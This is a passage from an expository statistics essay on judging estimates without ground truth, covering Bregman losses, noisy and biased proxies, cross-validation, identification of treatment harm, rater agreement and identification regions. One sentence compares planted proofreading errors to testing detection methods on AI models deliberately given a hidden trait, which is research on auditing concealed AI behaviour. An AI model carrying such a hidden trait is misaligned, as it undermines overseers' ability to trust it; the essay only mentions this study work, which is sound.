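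Absolute error is lowest, on average, when the forecast is the median, which for such an outcome is 0. It is a sensible choice for someone who wants the median and can record the outcome exactly, but measurement error can make a wrong forecast score better than the correct one, even when the instrument is unbiased. Suppose a quantity is always 0, and an instrument reads 1 too low three times in four and 3 too high otherwise. The readings average 0, but their median is −1. Scored against the readings, the correct forecast of 0 has an expected absolute error of 1.5, while a forecast of −1 has an expected absolute error of 1.

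Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove that replacing unbiasedness with another condition on the proxy does not make comparisons of median forecasts safe, unless the proxy equals the true outcome. Economists have often used absolute error to compare forecasts of inflation and GDP growth, which statistical agencies measure with error. Hoga and Dimitriadis advise extreme caution in interpreting those comparisons.

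### Losses that are consistent for the mean

A loss on observed outcomes is a *consistent scoring function* for a quantity such as the mean or the median if reporting that quantity minimizes the expected loss, whatever the distribution of the outcomes. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

Many other losses are also consistent for the mean. Take any strictly convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upwards throughout, and define

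*L*(*a*, *y*) = φ(*y*) − φ(*a*) − φ′(*a*)(*y* − *a*)

This is a *Bregman loss*. If one draws the tangent to the graph of φ at *a*, the loss is the vertical gap between the graph and the tangent at *y*. Three choices of φ give losses that have already come up:

| φ(*y*) | Bregman loss | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| *y*² | (*y* − *a*)² | any number |
| −ln *y* | *y*/*a* − ln(*y*/*a*) − 1 | positive numbers |
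| *y* ln *y* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *y*) | −ln *a* after a success, −ln(1 − *a*) after a failure | 0 or 1 |

The second is the *v*/*s* loss from the estimation of a variance, and the third is the logarithmic score.

Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, give a short proof that all Bregman losses are consistent for the mean. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to *a* is −φ″(*a*)(E[*Y*] − *a*). Since φ″ is positive, the expected loss falls until *a* reaches the mean and then rises, for any choice of φ.

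The noise identity holds for the whole family too. The only term that contains both *a* and *y* is φ′(*a*)(*y* − *a*), which is linear in *y*, so averaging over outcomes simply replaces *y* with θ there. The result is

E[*L*(*a*, *Y*)] = *L*(*a*, θ) + E[φ(*Y*)] − φ(θ)

The last two terms do not contain *a*, and for squared error they equal the variance of *Y*.

No losses outside the Bregman family have this property. Mühlemann and Ziegel (2025), in *T-calibration in semi-parametric models*, recount Savage's 1971 proof that, under mild conditions, every loss consistent for the mean is a Bregman loss. Hoga and Dimitriadis show that Bregman losses are also exactly the losses for which an unbiased proxy leaves the expected difference in loss between two forecasts unchanged. To their surprise, no other losses qualify even if the proxy only has to preserve which forecast is better, and not by how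 much.

All this assumes that people may report any number they like. The mean of a success or failure is usually neither 0 nor 1, so someone who must predict 0 or 1 can't report it. Different Bregman losses can then lead to different predictions. If the probability of success *p* is 0.45, predicting failure minimises expected squared error, but predicting success minimises the expected Bregman loss with φ(*y*) = *e*⁻ʸ. Lieli and colleagues compare this with a financial analyst who must say buy, hold or sell instead of giving an expected return.

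### Comparing volatility forecasts

These results matter for forecasts of a share's daily variance, which analysts score against a proxy such as the squared daily return. A few extreme days can dominate the squared errors, so many analysts switched to absolute errors or to errors in the logarithm or square root of the variance.

Patton examined nine losses in use and found that only two, squared error and the *v*/*s* loss (which econometricians call QLIKE), make the true variance the best forecast. With normally distributed returns, the best forecasts under the other seven range from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it. This helps explain why earlier studies that used several losses kept finding different winners.

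One of the seven loss functions is the squared difference between the absolute return and the square root of the forecast. The forecast that minimizes it on average is the square of the mean absolute return, which for normal returns with zero mean is 2/π (about 0.64) times the variance. This forecast is too low because the absolute return underestimates the standard deviation on average, even though the squared return is an unbiased estimate of the variance.

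A more accurate proxy, such as *realised variance* (the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day), reduces the bias. In a simple model with constant volatility during each day, the best forecast under the same loss rises from 0.64 of the true variance to about 0.96 with half-hourly returns and 0.99 with five-minute returns. But reliable data at such short intervals do not exist for most assets.

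Patton's proof that only Bregman losses preserve the ranking assumes a continuous proxy, so it does not cover binary outcomes such as loan defaults. The noise identity does not require a continuous proxy, so it applies to binary outcomes too.

### When consistent losses disagree

Every strictly consistent loss for the mean has its lowest expected value only at the true mean, but two such losses can rank two wrong forecasts differently. If *p* is 0.01, an estimate of 0.001 has a lower expected squared error than an estimate of 0.02 but a worse expected logarithmic score.

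Patton found a disagreement of this kind in forecasts of IBM's daily variance over 2,500 days. One method averaged the squared returns of the previous 60 days, and the other, RiskMetrics, gave more weight to recent days. RiskMetrics did better under QLIKE, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level with all three proxies built from intraday returns. Under squared error, the 60-day average had the lower loss, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) likewise shows that two losses can both be robust to a noisy proxy and still give completely contradictory rankings.

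*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) gives conditions under which all Bregman losses must rank two forecasters the same way. One forecaster must have all the information the other has, both must use models that are correct given their information, and neither model may contain estimation error. Estimates of *p* from ten trials never meet the last condition.

An example from the same paper violates only the condition about information. The outcome is the sum of three independent parts: a regular part that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a crisis that subtracts 5 with probability 0.05, and standard normal noise. One forecaster sees the regular part, and the other sees whether there is a crisis. Each reports the correct mean given what they know. Under squared error, the expected losses are 2.19 for the first and 2.00 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Under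 the Bregman loss with φ(*y*) = 8*e*^(*y*/2), which penalizes errors more heavily when values are high, the losses are 1.79 and 2.12, so the ranking reverses.

A wrong model causes a similar problem even with unlimited data. Suppose *Y* equals *X*² plus noise, where *X* is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and an analyst fits a straight line. Least squares gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2. Another Bregman loss, which puts more weight on low forecasts, gives an intercept of 0.75 and a slope of 1. A third, which puts more weight on high forecasts, gives an intercept of −3 and a slope of 4. The lines differ because each is the best available under its own loss.

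Mühlemann and Ziegel prove a partial converse for models that can shift all their predictions up or down. If the same parameters are best under every consistent loss, the model must be *calibrated*, meaning that the outcomes for which it predicts a given value average to that value. Calibration is weaker than correctness, since a model that leaves out relevant information can still be calibrated.

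Patton concludes that people who ask for forecasts should announce the exact loss they will use, not just that they want the mean. In his comparison of American inflation forecasts, professional forecasters did slightly better than consumers under squared error, but the order changed under Bregman losses that penalized errors in one direction more heavily. A consistent loss doesn't reward a forecaster for reporting the wrong quantity, but someone choosing between two imperfect estimates still has to decide which errors matter most.

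### How many outcomes it takes

The noise cancels from the expected difference between two scores, but it remains in any actual record. Suppose *p* is 0.01, and we want to tell the correct forecast, 0.01, from a forecast of 0.02. For each outcome *y*, the squared error of the second minus that of the first is

(*y* − 0.02)² − (*y* − 0.01)² = 0.0003 − 0.02*y*

So the correct forecast gains 0.0003 after every failure and loses 0.0197 after every success. Its average gain is 0.0001 per outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.00199. The standard error of the average over *n* outcomes is 0.00199/√*n*, and the expected gain equals two standard errors when *n* is about 1,600.

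Those 1,600 outcomes would include only about sixteen successes. The wrong forecast would still score better about 3 per cent of the time, and the observed gain would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that share to 80 per cent would take roughly 3,200 outcomes.

In general, if one forecast is correct and the other is off by *d*, the number needed is

*n* = 16 Var(*Y*)/*d*²

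so halving the gap between the forecasts quadruples the number of outcomes.

When both forecasts are fixed, the one closer to the proportion of successes in the new record has the lower squared error. Scoring is more useful for choosing a rule to apply to many quantities. Suppose a factory has machines whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It tests each machine ten times, counts the successes *x*, estimates the success rate with both *x*/10 and (*x* + 1)/12, and then scores both estimates on one more trial. The expected squared error of (*x* + 1)/12 is lower by 0.0028 per machine, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.038, so about 730 machines are enough for an expected lead of two standard errors. The factory would then have good evidence about which rule to use, but not about which estimate is closer to the true rate for any particular machine.

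A less noisy proxy also reduces the number of outcomes needed. Suppose a share's returns are normal with constant variance, and one forecast of the variance is correct while another is 20 per cent too high. By the formula above, separating them with squared daily returns takes about 800 days. Using five-minute returns cuts the variance of the proxy by a factor of 78 in Patton's simple model, so about ten days would be enough.

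A proxy can be worth using even when the outcome itself is available. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) replaces an observed daily outcome with a proxy that is more informative about the quantity being forecast. Hoga and Dimitriadis applied the same idea to forecasts of American GDP growth. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should beat those made two or four quarters ahead, and they found stronger evidence of this when they used a measure of growth that combines spending and income data than when they used less precise measures.

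### Stein's unbiased risk estimate

Statisticians often want to know an estimator's error before any new outcomes arrive. The identity with the covariance term suggests a way to find it. Rearranged, it says that

mean square error = E[(*Y* − *a*)²] − Var(*Y*) + 2 Cov(*Y*, *a*)

The first term is the expected squared distance between the estimate and the data, which we can estimate directly from the data. If the variance is known, only the covariance remains unknown.

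Stein solved this problem for normal noise in 1981, and Wong (2005), in *Estimation of the Loss of an Estimate*, extends the solution to other distributions. Suppose *Y* is normal with mean θ and known variance σ², and the estimate is *g*(*Y*). The normal density *f* satisfies (*y* − θ)*f*(*y*) = −σ²*f*′(*y*). Multiplying by *g*(*y*) and integrating by parts gives

Cov(*Y*, *g*(*Y*)) = σ² E[*g*′(*Y*)]

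So the covariance depends on how steeply the estimate rises with the measurement, which anyone who knows the estimator can calculate. *Stein's unbiased risk estimate* is therefore

(*g*(*y*) − *y*)² + 2σ²*g*′(*y*) − σ²

If the estimate is the measurement itself, the slope is 1 and the formula gives σ², which is correct. If the estimate is always 0, the formula gives *y*² − σ². With a variance of 1 and a measurement of 0.5, that is −0.75, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula is right on average but can be far off for one measurement. It becomes useful when there are many quantities. Wong shows that for a large class of estimators, the variance of the formula's average error over *n* quantities shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

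To estimate the total error of several estimates, add up the formula over all of them. For the version of the James–Stein estimator that Efron and Morris used for baseball players, the total is *k* − (*k* − 3)²/*V*, where *k* is the number of players and *V* is the sum of the squared distances from the group average. Their 18 players had a *V* of about 19, so the estimated total error is about 6 for the shrunken averages and 18 for the early averages. The errors measured later were 5.01 and 17.56, so the first 45 turns at bat were enough to predict most of the improvement, at least in this season.

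The method relies on normal noise with a known variance. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the estimated error of the unadjusted measurements is half what it should be. The estimator must also have no jumps, because the method uses the estimator's slope, which does not reflect them. Hodges's estimator violates this condition because it halves the sample mean only when the mean is close to zero.

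For the ten trials, which are not normal, Wong's results give exact unbiased estimates of the mean square error for both rules:

*x*/10: *x*(10 − *x*)/900

(*x* + 1)/12: [1 + *x*(10 − *x*)/15]/144

After seven successes in ten trials, the unbiased estimates of mean squared error are 0.0233 for *x*/10 and 0.0167 for (*x* + 1)/12, so they favour (*x* + 1)/12. After ten failures they are 0 and 0.0069, so they favour *x*/10, even though its posterior expected loss under a uniform prior is more than twice that of (*x* + 1)/12. So an error estimate that is unbiased over all possible data sets can be badly misleading for the one that occurred.

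### Cross-validation

Cross-validation removes the need to calculate the covariance. If the trials are independent, each omitted trial has zero covariance with an estimate based on the other nine. The expected squared-error score is then the variance of a trial plus the mean squared error of the rule with nine trials. Using nine trials instead of ten makes little difference here. For *x*/*n*, the expected score is 1.11*p*(1 − *p*), compared with 1.10*p*(1 − *p*) for predicting a new trial from all ten.

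Cross-validation does not require normal noise or a known variance, and it works with any loss on observed outcomes. But it ranks estimators by their distance from the mean only if the loss is suitable. For example, when *p* is small, cross-validation under absolute error would still favour an estimate of 0.

As Hennig and Kutlukaya point out, leaving out one observation at a time also assumes that the observations are exchangeable. Even if they are, the omitted observation may not be independent of the others. Suppose someone ran five trials and recorded each one twice. When one record is left out, its copy remains among the other nine. The expected score of the plain proportion is then 0.99*p*(1 − *p*), whereas predicting a new trial would give 1.20*p*(1 − *p*). The first score is even lower than the *p*(1 − *p*) expected for someone who knew *p* exactly.

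In Hennig and Kutlukaya's simulation of 10,000 samples from an exponential distribution with a known median, the maximum likelihood estimate was closer to the true median than the sample median was in 6,098 samples. In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate has about half the mean square error of the sample median, so even a method with a large average advantage can do worse in many individual samples. Cross-validation with absolute loss chose the maximum likelihood estimate over the sample median in 6,617 samples.

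They take this as a sign that cross-validation can identify the better method quite reliably. It usually picks the method that is better on average, without using the fact that the distribution is exponential. But the two counts do not show how often it picked the better estimate for a given sample. If its choice were unrelated to which estimate was closer to the true value, it would still have picked the closer one in about 54 per cent of samples.

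### Learning and checking with the same data

There is a general reason to expect cross-validation to give little information about the error in a particular sample. Meng (2024), in *A Heisenberg-esque Uncertainty Principle for Simultaneous (Machine) Learning and Error Assessment*, begins with a textbook case. For normal measurements, the sample mean and variance are independent. Statisticians estimate the squared error of the mean by dividing the sample variance by *n*. This estimate is correct on average but unrelated to the actual squared error in the sample at hand, so a sample whose mean is far from the truth is no more likely than any other to have a large estimated error.

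Meng then describes a 2024 result by Bates and colleagues about cross-validation in linear regression with normal noise. The actual prediction error depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, whereas the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the fitted line. Because the coefficients and residuals are independent, the actual error and its estimate are also independent of each other.

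Meng's explanation is that an efficient estimator leaves no information in the data for checking it. If some other feature of the data were correlated with the estimate's error, one could improve the estimate by predicting part of the error and subtracting it. Let ρ be the correlation between the error and an unbiased assessment of it. Subtracting the predictable part reduces the mean square error by the fraction ρ², so at least that fraction of the estimator's mean square error is avoidable.

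Suppose someone has ten independent measurements of a quantity, each with error variance σ², and averages nine, keeping the tenth as a check. The difference between the average and the tenth measurement is an unbiased estimate of the average's error, and its squared correlation with that error is 0.1. The average's mean square error is σ²/9, and using all ten measurements would have reduced it by a tenth, to σ²/10. If they instead average five and compare the result with the average of the other five, the squared correlation rises to 0.5, but using all ten would have halved the mean square error.

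Meng's inequality applies to the error in one sample, under squared loss and with unbiased assessments. It does not rule out using cross-validation to compare the average errors of two methods. Meng still thinks it may be wise to set aside some data for checking, especially in machine learning, where people often tune methods by trial and error with little theory.

Once someone has estimated *p* from the number of successes, nothing else in the ten trials can help check the estimate. Given seven successes, every order of the results is equally probable whatever *p* is, so a run of failures at the end is no evidence that 0.7 is too high.

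## When observations cannot settle which estimate is right

Ten trials are too few to show whether 0.700 or 0.667 is closer to *p*, but enough further trials would. Other quantities would remain uncertain even with unlimited data, because two different true values would produce exactly the same observations.

*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) gives the standard definitions. Let θ be a full description of a situation, including its hidden parts. Two descriptions θ₁ and θ₂ are *observationally equivalent* if they give the observable data the same probability distribution. A quantity *a*(θ) is *identified* if *a*(θ₁) = *a*(θ₂) whenever θ₁ and θ₂ are observationally equivalent. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, as Basse and Bojinov (2020) recount in *A general theory of identification*. He wanted to distinguish the uncertainty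 due to small samples from the limits that would remain even with infinitely many observations.

A predictive criterion scores an estimate against the recorded outcomes. If the outcomes have the same distribution under θ₁ and θ₂, every estimate has the same expected score under both, whatever the loss function. A prior doesn't solve the problem, because every data set is as probable under θ₁ as under θ₂. Someone who starts out thinking θ₁ three times as probable as θ₂ will still think so after a million observations.

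### Two populations with the same trial results

Suppose a large randomized trial finds that 70 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 40 per cent recover without it. Here are two populations that would produce this result:

| What would happen to the patient | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without treatment | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 0.30 | 0.60 |
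| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 0.30 |
| Does not recover either way | 0.30 | 0 |

In population A the treatment harms nobody, and in population B it prevents 30 per cent of patients from recovering. Each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so the trial measures only the two recovery rates, which are the same in both populations. These rates identify the average effect, a gain of 30 percentage points, but not the share of patients harmed. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people often mistakenly expect a randomized trial to reveal how many patients benefit.

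Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from online platforms. If half of users click under the old design and half under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus proves that the share harmed can be identified from the data only in the extreme case where, within each group of people with the same recorded characteristics, everyone has the same outcome under at least one of the two options.

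How much this matters depends on the loss function. Let a patient's effect be 1 if only the treatment leads to recovery, −1 if only its absence does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a doctor reports a single number *a* as the effect on a patient. The expected squared error is (*a* − 0.3)² plus the variance of the effect, which is 0.21 in population A and 0.81 in population B. The best estimate is therefore 0.3 in both, and the doctor can find it from the trial, but can't find out how large the error will be. Under absolute error the best estimate is the median effect, which is 0 in population A and 1 in population B, and the doctor couldn't learn which to report from any trial of this kind.

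Decisions can depend on the difference too. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) studies loss functions that depend on what would have happened under the option not chosen. If each patient the treatment cures counts as 1 and each patient it harms counts as −3, treating everyone is worth 0.3 per patient in population A and −0.3 in population B. If each harm counts as −1 instead, the value is 0.3 in both. When a loss is a sum of separate terms for the outcome under each option, its average can be calculated from the two recovery rates alone.

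Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment decisions on outcomes that never happened. They would judge a treatment by the outcomes that actually follow, which in this example favours treating everyone. The question itself may also not make sense. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that learning one person's missing outcome requires treating that outcome as a fixed quantity. If recovery depends partly on chance, it may not be clear what "would have recovered" means. I find the objection about decisions less convincing than the one about meaning, since a doctor who has promised to do no harm has an obvious reason to care which population is real.

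More data of the same kind will not separate the two populations, as *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) explains for observation schemes in general. A different kind of data might. For a recurring condition such as migraine, a doctor can treat one of a patient's attacks and leave the next untreated. This reveals both outcomes only if the attacks are alike and the first treatment has no lasting effect. The comparison is impossible for a condition that happens only once.

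### Good predictions from a wrong model

Identification problems arise even when the model is correct. Another difficulty arises when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data. Steinhardt describes this difficulty in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a post about inferring people's values from their behaviour. If the model is correct, then with enough data and under some technical conditions, choosing the parameters that predict best will recover the true ones. But it may not be clear what the true parameters of a misspecified model would be.

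A latent variable can have a true value even when the model is wrong. A customer prefers some drinks to others whether or not a shop's model of its customers is accurate. Labeling a variable in the model "the customer's preference" does not make it match what the customer wants, even if the model has been fitted to purchases.

Steinhardt's example is a model that leaves out the weather. To illustrate with numbers, suppose 80 per cent of customers buy a cold drink on warm days and 20 per cent on cool days, and warm and cool days are equally common. The shop doesn't record the temperature, but it records whether customers wear sunglasses, which 90 per cent do on warm days and 10 per cent on cool ones. Of the customers with sunglasses, 74 per cent buy a cold drink, compared with 26 per cent of the others. In a model fitted to these records, sunglasses will indicate a taste for cold drinks, and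 the model's predictions will be right on average as long as the pattern lasts. If the shop gives every customer sunglasses on a cool day, the model will predict that 74 per cent will buy a cold drink, but only 20 per cent will.

More records from ordinary days would make the 74 per cent figure more precise but would not correct the mistake. Steinhardt mentions a more serious case, the design of timber auctions. A government needs to know how much bidders value the timber to predict how they would bid under different rules.

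Steinhardt proposes still judging models by their predictions, but requiring those predictions to be good in many different situations, including ones that have not occurred. A model that meets this requirement must get right any feature of a person's preferences that would change their behaviour in one of those situations. Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train such a model, since nobody observes most of the situations. One commenter argues that the real problem is the data, which may be plentiful but not varied enough to reveal the latent variable. Both diagnoses suggest collecting data under conditions that differ in relevant ways. Neither helps identify a feature that would not affect behaviour in any situation.

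### When better prediction means a better estimate

Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*, used simulations to find out when models that predict better also give better estimates of a hidden parameter. The parameter was the effect of a treatment *x* on an outcome *y*. Their simulated data also contained four other variables:

| Variable | Role | Effect of including it in the model |
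|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ | affects both *x* and *y* | removes bias |
| *z*₂ | affects only *y* | makes the estimate more precise |
| *z*₃ | affects only *x* | makes the estimate less precise |
| *z*₄ | is affected by both *x* and *y* | adds bias |

The best model therefore includes *z*₁ and *z*₂ and leaves out the other two. Scholz and Bürkner compared it with four models that each wrongly include or omit one variable. They combined these five sets of variables with twelve assumptions about the shape of the outcome's distribution and how it depends on the variables, which gave 60 models. They simulated 28,800 data sets of 100 observations and fitted all 60 models to each, for a total of 1,728,000 fits.

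They measured prediction by the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to omitted observations, then checked whether models that predicted better also had a smaller error in the treatment effect. They only compared models that included the same variables. When those variables allowed an unbiased estimate, better prediction generally went with a smaller error. For outcomes with only a lower limit, this was true in 95 to 99 per cent of data sets, depending on the simulated conditions, and the error fell by about half between the worst and best predictors they plotted. For outcomes with both a lower and an upper limit, it was true in 63 to 94 per cent.

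The pattern was less reliable when the models left out *z*₁ (59 to 79 per cent) or included *z*₄ (51 to 93 per cent). False positives were a greater problem. When the treatment had no effect, these biased models either produced false positives nearly every time or produced them more often the better they predicted.

Scholz and Bürkner conclude that prediction is a safe guide if all the models being compared share the same unbiased choice of variables. This condition is demanding because the analyst must know which variables affect which before comparing any predictions. The comparisons of error also included only models with the correct mathematical link between the variables and the outcome, which an analyst with real data might not know.

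Prediction error is a bad criterion for choosing which variables to include. Suppose *x* has no effect on *y*, the two are independent with variance 1 each, and *z*₄ is their sum plus independent noise of variance 1. A regression of *y* on *x* alone correctly gives an effect of zero, with an expected squared prediction error of 1. Adding *z*₄ halves the prediction error to 0.5 but changes the estimated effect of *x* to −0.5. Unlimited data would not fix this, and cross-validation would almost certainly choose the second regression.

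### AIC and BIC

Finding the right model and predicting well can conflict even when one of the candidates is correct, as AIC and BIC, two formulas for choosing the size of a model, illustrate. For each parameter, AIC subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood, while BIC subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is 2.3 for a hundred observations.

Suppose the data are *n* measurements with variance 1. The smaller model assumes that their true mean is zero, and the larger one estimates the mean by the sample average *ȳ*. The larger model's log-likelihood is higher by *nȳ*²/2. AIC therefore chooses the larger model if *nȳ*² is above 2, and BIC does so if it is above ln *n*. With a hundred measurements, the sample average must be more than 0.141 from zero for AIC and 0.215 for BIC. The results depend on the true mean:

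| | True mean 0 | True mean 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AIC chooses the larger model | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Chance that BIC chooses the larger model | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Mean square error after using AIC | 0.0057 | 0.0164 |
| Mean square error after using BIC | 0.0020 | 0.0273 |

If the true mean is zero, AIC has a 16 per cent chance of choosing the unnecessary parameter, however much data is collected. BIC's chance falls to 0.2 per cent with ten thousand measurements and approaches zero as more are added. If the true mean is not zero, both formulas will select the parameter given enough data. Therefore, only BIC converges on the right model in both cases.

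Because BIC is more cautious than AIC, it more often misses a small nonzero mean. Always estimating the mean gives a mean square error of 1/*n*. After using AIC, the error is at most about 1.65 times this, whatever the true mean is. After using BIC, it can be 2.8 times as large with a hundred measurements and 5.2 times as large with ten thousand, and the worst case keeps growing as the number of measurements increases.

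Scholz and Bürkner list AIC among the predictive measures that researchers commonly use to choose models meant to explain the data. In Sober's corn example, AIC gave a better score to a hypothesis known to be false because that hypothesis was likely to predict better. Choosing an explanatory model by its predictive score can therefore go wrong even when no variable is missing.

### Biased proxies

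Noise in a proxy cancels when we compare estimates under a suitable loss, but bias does not. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in statistical models that help people make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. A judge may want to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether the police arrested earlier defendants again.

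Suppose 20 per cent of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, but the police catch half of the reoffenders in the first district and four fifths in the second. The rearrest rates are then 10 and 16 per cent. Scoring estimates against rearrests favours these rates over the correct estimate of 20 per cent in both districts, and a longer record makes that result more certain. The rearrest rates also make defendants in the second district look more dangerous than those in the first.

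Guerdan and colleagues call this *outcome measurement error* and describe four other sources of bias that arise when earlier decisions influenced the records. A tutoring programme may have kept struggling students from failing, so similar students now seem unlikely to fail even without tutoring. Courts learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge granted bail. Judges also released some groups more often than others, so the records contain too few cases from the other groups. A judge may also have acted on something that is not in the records but affects reoffending, in which case the usual statistical corrections fail.

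One recommendation is to separate the *measurement model*, which describes how the proxy relates to the quantity of interest, from the *prediction model*, which predicts the result. New data can test the prediction model, but good performance there does not show whether the proxy was a good one. Of 72 experiments on how people use such predictions, 66 assumed that the proxy and the target were the same, that people and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

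One check they describe is a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which researchers imagine that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what worries would remain. In the two districts, a perfect forecast of rearrests would still leave out the offenders whom the police never caught. Another check is to train a model on one proxy and test it against others, such as violent offences or missed court dates. Good results on several proxies are encouraging, unless the proxies share a bias. Rearrests and convictions, for example, both depend on where the police patrol.

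### Cases with a known answer

When the true value is unknown, researchers can test an estimator on other cases where the true value is known. In a *known-truth test*, they simulate or build those cases, so they can calculate the errors directly. Scholz and Bürkner did this with simulations, and could not have measured the error in the treatment effect without knowing its true value.

A simulation's result depends on which values of *p* it uses. When *p* is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, (*x* + 1)/12 does better than *x*/10. Drawing *p* evenly from 0 to 0.1 reverses the ranking, just as changing the prior did. Both simulations are correct, but neither shows which values of *p* occur in practice. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design simulated data around the problem their method is meant to solve, which can make them overconfident about how well it will do elsewhere.

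Planting known cases among real ones reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose an editor adds twenty mistakes to a manuscript, and a proofreader finds sixteen of them along with forty genuine ones. If the proofreader catches genuine mistakes at the same rate, 80 per cent, there are about fifty in all, and ten remain. But the writer's own mistakes may be harder to spot than the editor's. If the proofreader catches only half of them, there are eighty in all, and forty remain. The counts of sixteen and forty fit both possibilities equally well. Researchers face the same difficulty when they test detection methods on AI models that they have given a hidden trait.

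Testing an estimator on cases where the truth is known is still a good way to expose failures. An estimator that does badly on easy cases, where every assumption holds, is unlikely to do better on real ones. A good result is more persuasive if the test covers a wide range of cases and the estimator does well on all of them.

### Agreement between raters

Agreement between raters can also substitute for the truth. If two people independently label the same comment as abusive, each label seems to support the other. *Latent class models* use such agreement to estimate accuracy. They treat the true label as a latent variable and assume that, given the true label, one rater's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

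Suppose two raters label a thousand comments, half of which are abusive. Each rater labels any comment correctly with probability *a*, whether or not it is abusive, and their mistakes are independent. They therefore disagree on a share 2*a*(1 − *a*) of the comments. If they disagree on 76 comments, or 7.6 per cent, then *a* is 0.96 or 0.04. Assuming the raters do better than chance, each appears to be 96 per cent accurate.

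Now suppose that 200 of the comments are ironic, and both raters misread all of them. On the other 800 comments, each rater is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Each rater's overall accuracy is then 76 per cent. But the labels come out the same:

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "abusive" | 462 | 462 |
| Both raters say "not abusive" | 462 | 462 |
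| The raters disagree | 76 | 76 |
| Accuracy of each rater | 96% | 76% |
| Comments that both get wrong | about 2 | 202 |

The two situations are observationally equivalent, so we could not distinguish them even by collecting a million more comments. The raters look excellent because they make the same mistakes.

Adding a third rater can make the conclusion worse. Suppose this rater understands irony and is right on 90 per cent of all comments, with mistakes unrelated to those of the other two. The third rater agrees with each of them on only 70.8 per cent of comments. A latent class model that assumes independent mistakes fits all three sets of labels perfectly, but it estimates that the first two raters are 96 per cent accurate and that the third, who is actually the most accurate, is only 73 per cent accurate.

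The same problem affects *peer prediction*, which pays raters according to how well their reports predict other raters' reports. It can give raters a reason to report honestly when nobody can check the answers, provided their beliefs about one another meet certain conditions. But honest raters can share a misunderstanding. Under the simplest scheme, which pays for each match with another rater, someone who labelled every comment correctly would match one of the first two raters 76 per cent of the time, while someone with the same blind spot as those raters would match 92 per cent of the time and earn more.

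Agreement is better evidence when the raters would make mistakes for different reasons, for example if one reads the comments and another interviews the people who received them. Even then, it is an assumption that their errors are independent. Checking some of the agreed labels by a more careful method would help more than adding raters with the same training.

### Reporting a range

Someone who doesn't want to rely on an untestable assumption can report every value compatible with the data. Basse and Bojinov call this set the *identification region*. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they support a proposal, 600 reply, and 420 of those say yes. Total support is 42 per cent if none of the other 400 support it and 82 per cent if all of them do. Assuming that the people who did not reply resemble those who did gives a single estimate of 70 per cent. Basse and Bojinov would call that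 assumption *irrefutable*, because no set of replies could contradict it.

The same approach works for the treatment. If 70 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 40 per cent without it, the share harmed lies between 0 and 30 per cent. Kallus gives a formula that narrows such ranges using what is known about each patient. If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the recovery rates with and without treatment in a group of similar patients, the share harmed in that group is at least *m*₀ − *m*₁, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *m*₀ and 1 − *m*₁. Averaging these limits over the groups gives the limits for all patients.

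Suppose half the patients are young and recover at rates of 60 per cent with treatment and 70 per cent without, while the other half are old and recover at rates of 80 and 10 per cent. The overall rates are still 70 and 40 per cent. The treatment harms between 10 and 40 per cent of the young and between 0 and 10 per cent of the old, so it harms between 5 and 25 per cent of all patients. This rules out Population A, in which it harmed nobody. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) finds that a well-chosen split into two groups always gives the best possible lower limit, and another such split gives the best possible upper limit.

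These limits assume that the recovery rates are known exactly. A finite trial gives only estimates of the rates, so a report has to account for both the width of the range and the sampling error in its ends. Kallus developed a method for this that gives valid, though wider, limits even when some of the estimated rates are wrong.

A *sensitivity analysis* asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the survey, a majority supports the proposal unless fewer than 20 per cent of the people who did not reply support it. For the two raters, the unknown quantity is the share of comments that both are bound to misread:

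| Share of comments that both misread | Accuracy of each rater |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 30% | 66% |

The claim that each rater is at least 80 per cent accurate holds only if this share is below about 16 per cent. The labels cannot show whether it is, but someone who has read a sample of the comments may have an informed opinion.

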